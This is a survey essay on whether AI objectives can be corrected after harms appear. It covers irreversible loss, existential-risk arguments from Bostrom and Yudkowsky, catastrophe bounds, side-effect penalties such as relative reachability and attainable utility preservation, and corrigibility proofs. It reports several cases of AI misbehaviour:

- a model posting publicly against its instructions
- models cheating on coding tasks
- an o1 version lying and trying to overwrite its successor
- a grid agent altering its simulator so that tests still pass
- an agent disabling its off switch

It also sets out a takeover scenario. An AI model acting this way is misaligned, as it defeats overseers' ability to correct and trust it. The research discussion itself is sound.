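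Entrenchment also made correction harder. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was more intense than ever. OpenAI has since let customers choose a friendlier personality. It could still change the model within a day, but doing so now risked losing users, and Collingridge had named competition as one of the things that make mistakes harder to correct.

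### What defenders say about permanent harm

Defenders of correction accept that some losses are permanent. In 2025, OpenAI listed "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible results of AI failures. It also foresaw models whose risks outweigh their benefits, which it might test in controlled settings or offer only to trusted users. Collingridge went further with his rule against decisions that people cannot take in steps, which means avoiding some projects altogether. This version of the position allows people to prevent irreversible harms that they can identify.

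Defenders of correcting problems as they appear reply that irreversible harms are rare and that people can seldom identify them beforehand. A government that tries to block every permanent loss it can imagine will spend most of its effort on losses that were never going to happen, and will still miss the one that does. In one small example, OpenAI's long-running model was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but it also used a public site to post a faster way of training a small language model. OpenAI soon took the post down, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. The disclosure did no obvious harm, but nobody could have reversed it. OpenAI's tests had not covered this behaviour, so a list of known dangers would not have helped. Limiting access and monitoring for any breach of the user's instructions could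 help against the next leak, whatever it contains.

General resilience helps only if somebody is left in a position to recover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, makes this point in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI's position is that much of this knowledge has to come from running real systems, because theory alone cannot supply it. That answer works only if the failures of today's systems are similar enough to those of later, more dangerous systems to teach people how to prevent the later failures. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

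## The case that one irreversible loss can defeat the loop

Critics of the correction loop can accept that most harms are reversible and still reject the loop as a general remedy. They argue that one permanent loss can limit what all later revisions can achieve, and that the worst such loss would leave nobody to make them.

### A recommender that cannot recover one attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example can show how much a single permanent loss reduces utility. The illustration below adds a rule, not in their paper, that community well-being can fall but never rise again. The rest of the example stays the same. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, and the best possible utility is 20.

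Suppose the designers notice the damage when well-being has fallen to 2 and revise the objective perfectly from then on. Well-being takes up 4 of the 100 units in the budget. The other three attributes share the remaining 96, so each can reach about 5.66, and utility comes to 18.97. If the designers notice only when well-being has fallen to 0, the other three can each reach about 5.77, and utility comes to 17.32.

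Adding the attributes lets extra revenue make up for lost well-being. Multiplying them makes each one essential, because the product is zero if any attribute is zero. The table shows the best result perfect revision can reach under each assumption.

| Level at which well-being sticks | Best sum | Best product |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 625 |
| 4 | 19.87 | 593 |
| 2 | 18.97 | 362 |
| 1 | 18.23 | 190 |
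| 0 | 17.32 | 0 |

When utility is a sum, losing well-being entirely lowers the best possible result by 13 per cent. This loss is modest, but it leaves the platform slightly below the 17.6 it started with, however skilfully the designers revise the objective afterwards. When utility is a product, losing well-being entirely reduces utility to zero. The intermediate products deserve less weight because the size of their losses depends on the scale. Taking the fourth root of every product would keep the outcomes in the same order and leave zero at zero, but it would shrink the loss at level 2 from 42 per cent to 13.

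The damage therefore depends on how well other goods can substitute for the lost one and how far it fell before anyone noticed. In the sum column, the drop from 5 to 4 reduces the sum by only 0.13, while the drop from 1 to 0 reduces it by 0.91. Designers who notice the decline early lose very little, even though they can never reverse it.

Most goods on a platform probably fall between the two columns. Survival is much closer to the product, because revenue and diversity are worth nothing to people who are dead.

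### The argument from survival

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a risk endurable if the people affected can recover or find ways of coping, as a country can with a recession. A risk is terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly, as genocide does to a people. An *existential risk* is terminal for humankind as a whole. It would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

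Bostrom argues that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. They learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and dangerous animals by living through many of them, and their institutions and instincts grew out of that experience. People cannot learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so they have to foresee it and make sacrifices to prevent it. His first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but setting off a bomb was not a safe way to find out.

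Bostrom also lists a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Human life plays the role here that an unmentioned attribute plays in the recommender example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made an AI-specific version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first posted in June 2022. He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He grants that people can learn many things from earlier, weaker systems whose failures they survive. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, but he argues that they won't get those retries.

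Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, put the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One part of the book tells a story about how the disaster might happen. As *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out, the story comes with caveats that it is only an example. The underlying argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build an AI system that has the power to kill everyone, or to take control from them for good.
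2. The system will use that power unless its builders have solved alignment for systems of that strength.
3. It will succeed.
4. Experience with weaker systems will not give the builders the solution in time.

If all four are true, the correction loop fails where people need it most. Each of them is open to dispute, however.

Yudkowsky argues that somebody will build such a system because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others could too. One cautious company can't remove the danger by stopping at a safe level, and agreement among all the big developers would only delay it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely. This is partly a forecast about politics, and governments could prove it wrong.

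A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. According to the review, it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky's usual example of a successful attack shows why the chance of success is disputed. In it, an AI system emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into microscopic machines that spread around the world. He presents this as the least that a much smarter system could do. But nobody has built such machines, so how plausible people find the example depends largely on how much they think intelligence alone can achieve.

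There may also be no single critical try. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* connects the idea to the first moment, "if there is one", when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. In one version, an AI agent could take over alone. If a takeover required many systems to act together, people might catch one of them misbehaving and correct the rest while they still could.

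### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize part of this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes without regard to how the system brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. In their model, the designer supplies a proxy reward before the system knows anything about its environment. The system then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

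Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first runs on an untrained neural network and knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. It falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The best expected value from such an uninformed policy is the *contemporary value*, V₀. The second robot is superintelligent and knows its surroundings thoroughly, but it maximizes a reward function unrelated to what its designer wants, so it would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The best expected value in that case is the *primordial value*, which they take to be close to zero. They place a safety threshold, V†, between these two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

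This definition covers how bad the result is but not whether anyone could undo it. In the model, the objective never changes, so nobody gets a chance to reverse the result.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, ε)

Here p is the chance that a capable system aiming for the most attainable outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face. ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as ε shrinks toward zero. Roughly, the designer has to specify a safe outcome, which takes more information the rarer such outcomes are. That outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer also needs a long list of alternatives.

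The size of this requirement depends on V†, ε and p. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough to pick out a safe one. The terabyte estimate therefore requires safe outcomes to be extraordinarily rare. They may well be, since most ways of rearranging the world would leave it uninhabitable, but Marklund and colleagues assume this rather than measure it.

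The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Real feedback is more informative, because an operator who objects to one blackout reveals something about other blackouts. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, and gives a bound of the same form. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays just as large if the outcomes within a group are also equally attainable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work.

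In this model the danger comes from competence, so limiting competence helps. Marklund and colleagues penalize the system for straying from the harmless uninformed policies. They prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": even if the designer can supply very little information, some proxy and penalty strength yield more than V₀, provided that some of the uninformed policies might turn out better than others. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself or stop its training early. The theorem shows that a safe and useful setting exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it or guarantee a large benefit, and a system limited in this way may not be capable enough to cure cancer.

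None of this refutes the correction loop, because the main theorem covers only an objective that the designer sets at the start and never changes. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective. They also expect continual updating to work better than a fixed proxy, since the designer can react to what the system does and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open whether such updating can prevent catastrophe.

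In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The researchers accept that designers can patch any particular failure once someone identifies it, but there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. If a blackout reveals this failure, the operators can restore power and tighten the limits, but they cannot bring back anyone who died.

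### Whether smaller failures teach enough

Defenders of the loop can reply that many smaller failures would come before a fatal one, and that people would learn from them, as OpenAI did when its long-running model misbehaved in limited internal use.

Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity then has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred generations. But if the lessons from each generation halve the risk in the next, the total risk stays below 2 per cent, however many generations follow. The loop can therefore be safe even when one possible failure is fatal, as long as learning from smaller failures makes the fatal one much less likely.

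Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons would carry over. Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so they must train it under safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour continuing in dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has options that its predecessors lacked, and problems that developers suppressed in a weaker system may return. Some problems may not appear until late. For example, a system might behave well to deceive its operators, and it cannot overthrow them until it is strong enough.

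Gradual progress only partly solves this problem. If each system is slightly more capable than the one before, the last safe system should closely resemble the first dangerous one. But the safe system never had a real chance to take over, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what its successor would do if it had that chance.

Researchers could try to provoke these problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but he thinks they would have to predict every lethal problem, reproduce each in the right form and find solutions that still work on stronger systems. This standard seems too strict if the aim is to reduce the risk, since solving half the problems in advance could help a great deal. It makes more sense given his belief that disaster is close to certain by default, because if ten separate faults would each kill everyone, fixing five would not save anybody.

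*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to NASA's loss of the Mars Observer probe. Engineers had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth. The best guess afterwards was that a valve leaked fuel and oxidizer vapours into the feed lines during the eleven-month flight, and the mixture exploded when the engine restarted. The case is good evidence that careful testing can miss a fault that appears only in real conditions. It doesn't show how often that happens, since other probes have worked on their first flight. NASA could also study the failure and build another probe, and Yudkowsky thinks people would not have that opportunity with ASI.

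People also learn nothing from small failures unless they recognize them as warnings. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that clear warnings are unlikely and that plenty of unclear ones have already come. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude models cheating on coding problems, and a version of OpenAI's o1 model that lied and attempted to overwrite its successor. People caught and discussed these early failures, as defenders of the loop would expect. But developers went on to build more capable systems, so noticing a warning was evidently not enough to make them stop.

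### Whether compensation is enough

Another reply is that people can compensate for most permanent losses. The sum column in the table supports this, since a platform that loses all its community well-being can still recover most of its total value. Bostrom's endurable risks include damage that people never repair but learn to live with. He classes even a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable for humankind, which could eventually recover.

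He adds, however, that such a war could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. Rebuilding does not help the dead, so a loss that humankind can recover from may still be total for the people who suffer it. After extinction, nobody would be left to compensate.

The reply also concerns most losses, but a single irreversible loss is enough for the argument from survival. The reply does limit that argument's scope. The possibility of extinction is no reason to abandon the correction loop for a recommender whose well-being score has slipped from 5 to 4. A critic can keep the loop for such faults and ask for Bostrom's alternative, foresight and costly prevention, only where a failure could end the process of correction itself.

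## The case for making AI systems avoid irreversible steps

Some AI researchers would keep correcting objectives as problems appear, but have systems avoid steps that nobody can undo. Designers who got an objective wrong could then notice the harm and still repair it. They wouldn't have to foresee every way the objective might fail, as long as the system could still reach the states they might later ask for.

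*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the process of correcting an AI system's objective as a repeated game, with a revised objective in each round. A factory robot with a faulty objective might drive to the wrong place, which a better objective fixes in the next round. But if the robot breaks an expensive machine, no later objective can make use of that machine. Over the whole game, the robot should therefore preserve its ability to do well on the correct objective, even though nobody has written that objective down yet.

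Most methods for making AI systems avoid irreversible steps come from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers developed the main methods between 2017 and 2022 and tested them in mostly small simulated worlds.

### Counting the states that a step puts out of reach

A flat ban on irreversible steps would be too rigid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that breaks a vase because it is in the way with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both steps are permanent, but only the first is unnecessary. Their agent therefore pays a penalty, and its total for each step is

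reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world has departed from a baseline state, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty for walking through the vase outweighs the few seconds saved, but the penalty for making the omelette is smaller than the reward for it.

One candidate for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase, the baseline is out of reach and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over every state y the world could be in:

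d = average over all y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also lowers R the longer it takes to get there. Only losses of reachability count.

For example, suppose an agent in an empty room of 4 × 4 squares can push a box but not pull it. The box can be on any of the 16 squares and the agent on any of the other 15, so there are 240 states. While the box is on one of the four middle squares, the agent can walk around it and push it anywhere, so it can reach all 240 states. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can't get behind it and can only slide it along that wall. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't move it again. The table compares the two measures, with the box starting in the middle and travel time ignored.

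| Where the box ends up | States still in reach | Penalty for losing the way back | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another middle square | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| In a corner | 15 | 1 | 0.94 |

When an agent that has already pushed the box against a wall pushes it into the corner, the cruder measure adds no further penalty, while relative reachability adds another 0.19. If the agent loses one point per step and leaving the box in the corner saves two steps, a β of 3 raises the penalty for the shortcut to 2.8 points, so the agent does better to take the longer route.

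Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test on a small grid, where the shortest path to a goal pushed a box into a corner and a slightly longer one left it recoverable. Agents with no penalty and agents penalized using the cruder measure took the short path. Agents penalized using relative reachability took the longer one.

### Choosing the baseline

The penalty also depends on what the agent compares the world with. If it uses the starting state, it can be penalised for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference, this agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

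A second baseline, the *inaction baseline*, is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But this baseline causes trouble when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. After collecting the reward, the agent was still penalised because the vase was intact in its world but broken in the baseline, so it put the vase back on the belt. The version of relative reachability that ignores travel time didn't cause this behaviour, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty.

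Turner and his co-authors introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The agent is penalised once for each action, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating the future from both states, with the agent idle in each, and comparing the two. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three grids.

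The reachability measure still relies on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default, but they have no general way to define such defaults. The exact measure also can't be computed for a world much bigger than a small grid, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other.

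### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each one, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could achieve on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. Its penalty adds up how much each action changes these estimates compared with doing nothing:

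penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The agent divides the penalty by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its reward. Gains in ability are penalized as much as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown is better able to pursue almost any goal than one that has been switched off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

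Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids to see whether the agent would trap a box, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its world passed all five tests. Relative reachability in its original form failed the off-switch and vase tests. The researchers expect it would have passed with their baseline and their penalty for gains, so the result supports those two choices more than it supports measuring goals instead of states.

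A simpler AUP agent, which learned without a model, disabled its off switch. It had two steps in which to do so, so waiting at the first step barely reduced the value it could attain. With the discount factor in these experiments and a goal of staying on, disabling the switch immediately was worth 250 and waiting was worth 249. The penalty was the difference, 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250.

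Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0*, had thought that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, and Turner and colleagues counted damage to green cells, which the reward ignored, as side effects. Instead of choosing an auxiliary goal by hand, they trained a neural network to compress the agent's view of the game into one number, and the single auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

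| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

A cruder agent, which was penalized for every changed cell, did less damage than AUP on two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself, but it earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing. AUP penalized its agent only slightly for moving crates because the agent could put them back. The paper proves a limit on such penalties. If the agent can get between two states in k steps in either direction, the value of any goal worth at most one point per step differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At SafeLife's γ of 0.97, that limit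 is 1 point for a change the agent can undo in one step, 8.8 for one that takes ten steps, and about 33 for one it can never undo.

### Learning which steps are irreversible

Relative reachability and AUP need estimates of what the agent could do from each state. Other methods are meant to detect irreversible steps directly from experience. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017), the earliest of the four described here, trains one policy to do the task and another to return the world to its starting state. When the second policy's chances of success drop, the first has probably done something permanent. If the return fails, the agent asks a person to reset the world.

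In *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues used the fact that irreversible events happen in only one order. They trained a network to give each state a number that rises, on average, as a randomly acting agent moves through the world. Walking back and forth leaves the number level, but breaking a vase raises it, because the agent breaks vases and never mends them. In a seven-by-seven grid, the number rose by about the same amount with each broken vase, so the network had in effect learned to count them. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the number rose sharply when a box hit a wall. Designers can then penalize an agent for every rise.

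However, the signal is easily distorted. When the researchers added a clock to the grid, the number began to reflect changes in the clock as well as the vases. If the training data came from someone who repairs broken pottery, mending would look like the natural direction of time. In a simulation of a car rolling in a valley, the method worked only with friction, because motion without friction looks the same forwards and backwards.

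*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) applies a related test to pairs of states. A network learns to predict which state in a pair is more likely to come first. If the order is nearly always the same, the step between them is probably irreversible.

These three methods need no human labels, but *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few labels can help. Its method, PAINT, asks a person whether the agent could still have recovered from particular states. Once a run enters an irrecoverable state, every later state is also irrecoverable, so PAINT can find the turning point by binary search, which takes about 15 questions for a run of 25,000 steps. PAINT trains a classifier on the answers and uses it to penalize steps into irrecoverable states and to request a reset when the agent seems stuck.

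In a maze with trenches, PAINT labelled 200,000 states with an average of 3,260 questions. A simulated robot arm needed 80 resets while learning to place a mug on a table and 124 while learning to insert a peg, roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods, including *Leave No Trace* and *There Is No Turning Back*, needed considerably more resets, in some cases up to 15 times as many. The maze classifier was overcautious, marking nearly everything off the path to the goal as irrecoverable. This did no harm in the maze because the agent didn't need to leave the path.

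In all these tests, "irreversible" means that the agent cannot recover by itself. A person can still pick up the mug, and PAINT's agent learned what to avoid partly by dropping it. The results are good evidence that agents can learn to need less help, but they don't show that an agent could learn the same way to avoid losses that its helpers can't reverse either.

### Later work on corrigibility and language models

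Low-impact penalties have since become parts of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses one in a proof about *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, weighted so that earlier ones take priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact term is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see the whole world. It averages how much an action changes the agent's expectations about a set of auxiliary utilities, such as whether people can still switch the agent off.

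Nayebi's first theorem covers one round of a game in which the assistant can act immediately, wait for the human's decision or shut itself down. With the right weights on its objectives, the assistant's best policy is always to wait, leave the off switch working and send only true messages. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, and limits the chance of a violation if the agent learns each objective with only a small error. A large enough reward can justify damage in Krakovna and colleagues' scheme, but the task can never outweigh the low-impact term in Nayebi's, so the choice of auxiliary utilities matters more.

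Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi has to assume that an alert human supervisor will switch the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, given what she can observe.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested an AUP-style penalty on agents built from language models. One test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which people have labelled harms such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played while five copies of a weaker model scored its options, each on a different ethical question. The penalty measured how far these scores differed from those for the least harmful option. To hold violations at a rate the researchers had chosen, the method raised the penalty's weight after each violation and lowered it after each step without one.

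In one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned 54 points. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate was 10.9 per cent and the agent earned 49 points. A target of 5 per cent cut the rate to 6.2 per cent, but the agent earned only 39.5 points, not far above the 35 for always choosing the least harmful option. The method also kept violation rates close to their targets on a coding benchmark.

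This is useful for controlling frequent, survivable mistakes. But an agent that commits violations on 5 per cent of its steps is on target even if one of those violations is fatal, and a controller that tightens after each violation still corrects mistakes only after they happen. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they would also monitor individual actions.

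### Losses that a penalty cannot register

A penalty can measure only changes that appear in the agent's description of the world, so it might miss an attribute that the objective also left out. Suppose the agent in the four-by-four room records its own position but not the box's. Pushing the box into a corner then removes only one of sixteen states, the one in which the agent stands in that corner. The same loss now counts as 0.06 instead of 0.94.

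Turner and his co-authors partly answer this problem in *Conservative Agency*. They drew the auxiliary goals in its box-pushing grid at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect. A small number can be enough because goals overlap. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals nobody has thought of. If goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

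The room example shows why a few random goals can be enough to detect an irreversible loss. Suppose each goal gives all 240 states random scores, and a patient agent judges its prospects by the best state it can still reach. Each goal's highest-scoring state is equally likely to be any of the 240. Pushing the box into a corner puts 225 of them out of reach, so about 94 per cent of random goals lose their best state. The chance that none of five such goals loses its best state is roughly one in a million.

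Experiments only partly fit this reasoning. In SafeLife, agents with a single goal did well, but agents with four or eight did worse than the researchers expected. The researchers could not fully explain why, but they suspect that better tools for interpreting the learned estimates would help.

Random goals can protect attributes that designers left out of the objective, as long as the agent can observe those attributes. In SafeLife, for example, the reward ignored the green cells, but they were visible on the screen. If no sensor records an attribute, a random goal defined on the sensors' output can depend on it only through its effects on things the sensors do record.

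A more serious gap is that AUP measures the agent's abilities, while the correction loop is supposed to protect people's options. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* notes that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary estimates don't reflect. When a ChatGPT user quits a job on the assistant's encouragement, the user loses options, but the assistant can pursue its other goals as well as before. Designers could try to measure people's options instead, but the agent would then need a good model of each person's life, which is far more than the handful of random goals that AUP uses.

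### Harmless permanent acts and harmful reversible ones

Permanence is also an imperfect guide to harm. Posting a letter is irreversible, and relative reachability penalizes it according to how many states it rules out, whether or not anyone values those states. An agent might therefore receive a larger penalty for rearranging a heap of gravel than for burning a manuscript. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to recognize what matters, and an attribute nobody thinks of would get no special weight.

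An agent penalized too heavily for permanent actions may do nothing at all. In SafeLife, the AUP agent stopped moving entirely when the penalty weight was high. In the 2019 grids, it never reached the goal when this weight, λ, was above 1. Turner and his co-authors therefore propose that designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Too much caution is easier to correct than too little, because a designer can lower the weight but can't undo permanent damage. This assumes that nothing is lost while the agent stands still.

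The opposite error is harder to remove by tuning. A recommender could fill people's feeds with outrage for five years while remaining able to switch back to the old ranking in a single step. Relative reachability gives this a penalty of zero if it ignores how long states take to reach. AUP does penalize the detour, but the limit on its penalty depends on how quickly the agent could return, so the penalty for a change it can undo in one step stays small however long people have to live with it.

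Supporters of penalties on irreversible steps can reasonably leave reversible harms to later correction, which works well once someone notices the damage. But noticing can be slow, as it was with ChatGPT's flattery, and no such penalty would have helped OpenAI notice sooner.

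## The case that advanced AI could repair most losses

Penalizing irreversible steps requires judging which steps are irreversible, and people judge that by what current technology can undo. In 1900 a doctor could do almost nothing for a patient whose kidneys had failed. Dialysis and transplants later made the same failure treatable. Optimists about repair generalize from cases like this, arguing that most losses look permanent only because nobody yet knows how to reverse them, and that highly capable AI would supply much of the missing knowledge. People could then repair much of the damage that the correction loop fails to prevent.

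In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gives the most general argument that losses can be repaired. He claims that problems are soluble, meaning that people can bring about any physical change the laws of nature permit, given the right knowledge. Suppose some permitted change, such as clearing all the plastic from an ocean, stayed out of reach however much anyone learned. Something would have to explain why every attempt failed, and a regularity that no knowledge could get around would itself be a law of nature. The change would then be forbidden after all. On this argument, ignorance is the only obstacle to a permitted repair, although Deutsch doesn't promise that people will overcome it by any particular date.

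Bostrom calls a civilization *technologically mature* when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. A mature civilization could presumably extract helium from the air, so the loss of helium to the atmosphere would be irreversible only until civilization reached that stage.

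In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. One of his reasons is that a few researchers make a large share of the great discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck and that more skill would bring more discoveries. If he is right, a loss that people would have lived with for a century might last a decade. Measured roughly as depth multiplied by duration, a loss of 20 units a year would then total 200 units instead of 2,000, plus the resources spent on the repair.

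The period in Amodei's forecast begins only when sufficiently powerful AI exists, so the forecast has not yet had a proper test. But by late 2026 people had tried several ambitious repairs with the technology available, and how well the repairs worked depended heavily on how much information about the lost thing had survived.

### A library that seemed lost

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned the scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon. The scrolls are the only large library to survive from the classical world, and for centuries anyone who tried to unroll one risked destroying it. Scholars who opened part of one scroll, PHerc. 1667, in the 1980s gave it a readability score of zero (Kolirin, 2026, *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered*).

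In *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (June 2026), Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues reported reading everything legible on what remains of the scroll without opening it. They scanned it with X-rays in steps of 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre. A neural network picked out the rolled-up sheet in the scan, software traced and flattened it, and people corrected the errors. A second network searched for ink, which is hard to see because the ink and the charred papyrus are both largely carbon. This network had first learned to recognize ink from opened fragments, where infrared photographs show the writing. It examined only microscopic patches and had no training on letters or words, so it was less likely to produce plausible text that wasn't there. Nine papyrologists then transcribed the result and checked one another's readings.

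The text appears to be a Stoic work on ethics. A sharper scan of a second scroll made its ink directly visible, which provided a check on the method. *We read an entire scroll* (2026), an announcement by the Vesuvius Challenge, the prize competition behind the project, reports that this ink matched what contestants had read with machine learning in 2023.

Much more text may be recovered, since Angelotti and colleagues count 659 inventory numbers for unopened material, including 179 scrolls that may be complete or nearly so. Every work scholars have identified in the collection so far survives nowhere else. Reading the scrolls is still slow, however, and Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* offers $1 million to a team that can make another whole scroll readable with at most eight hours of human input.

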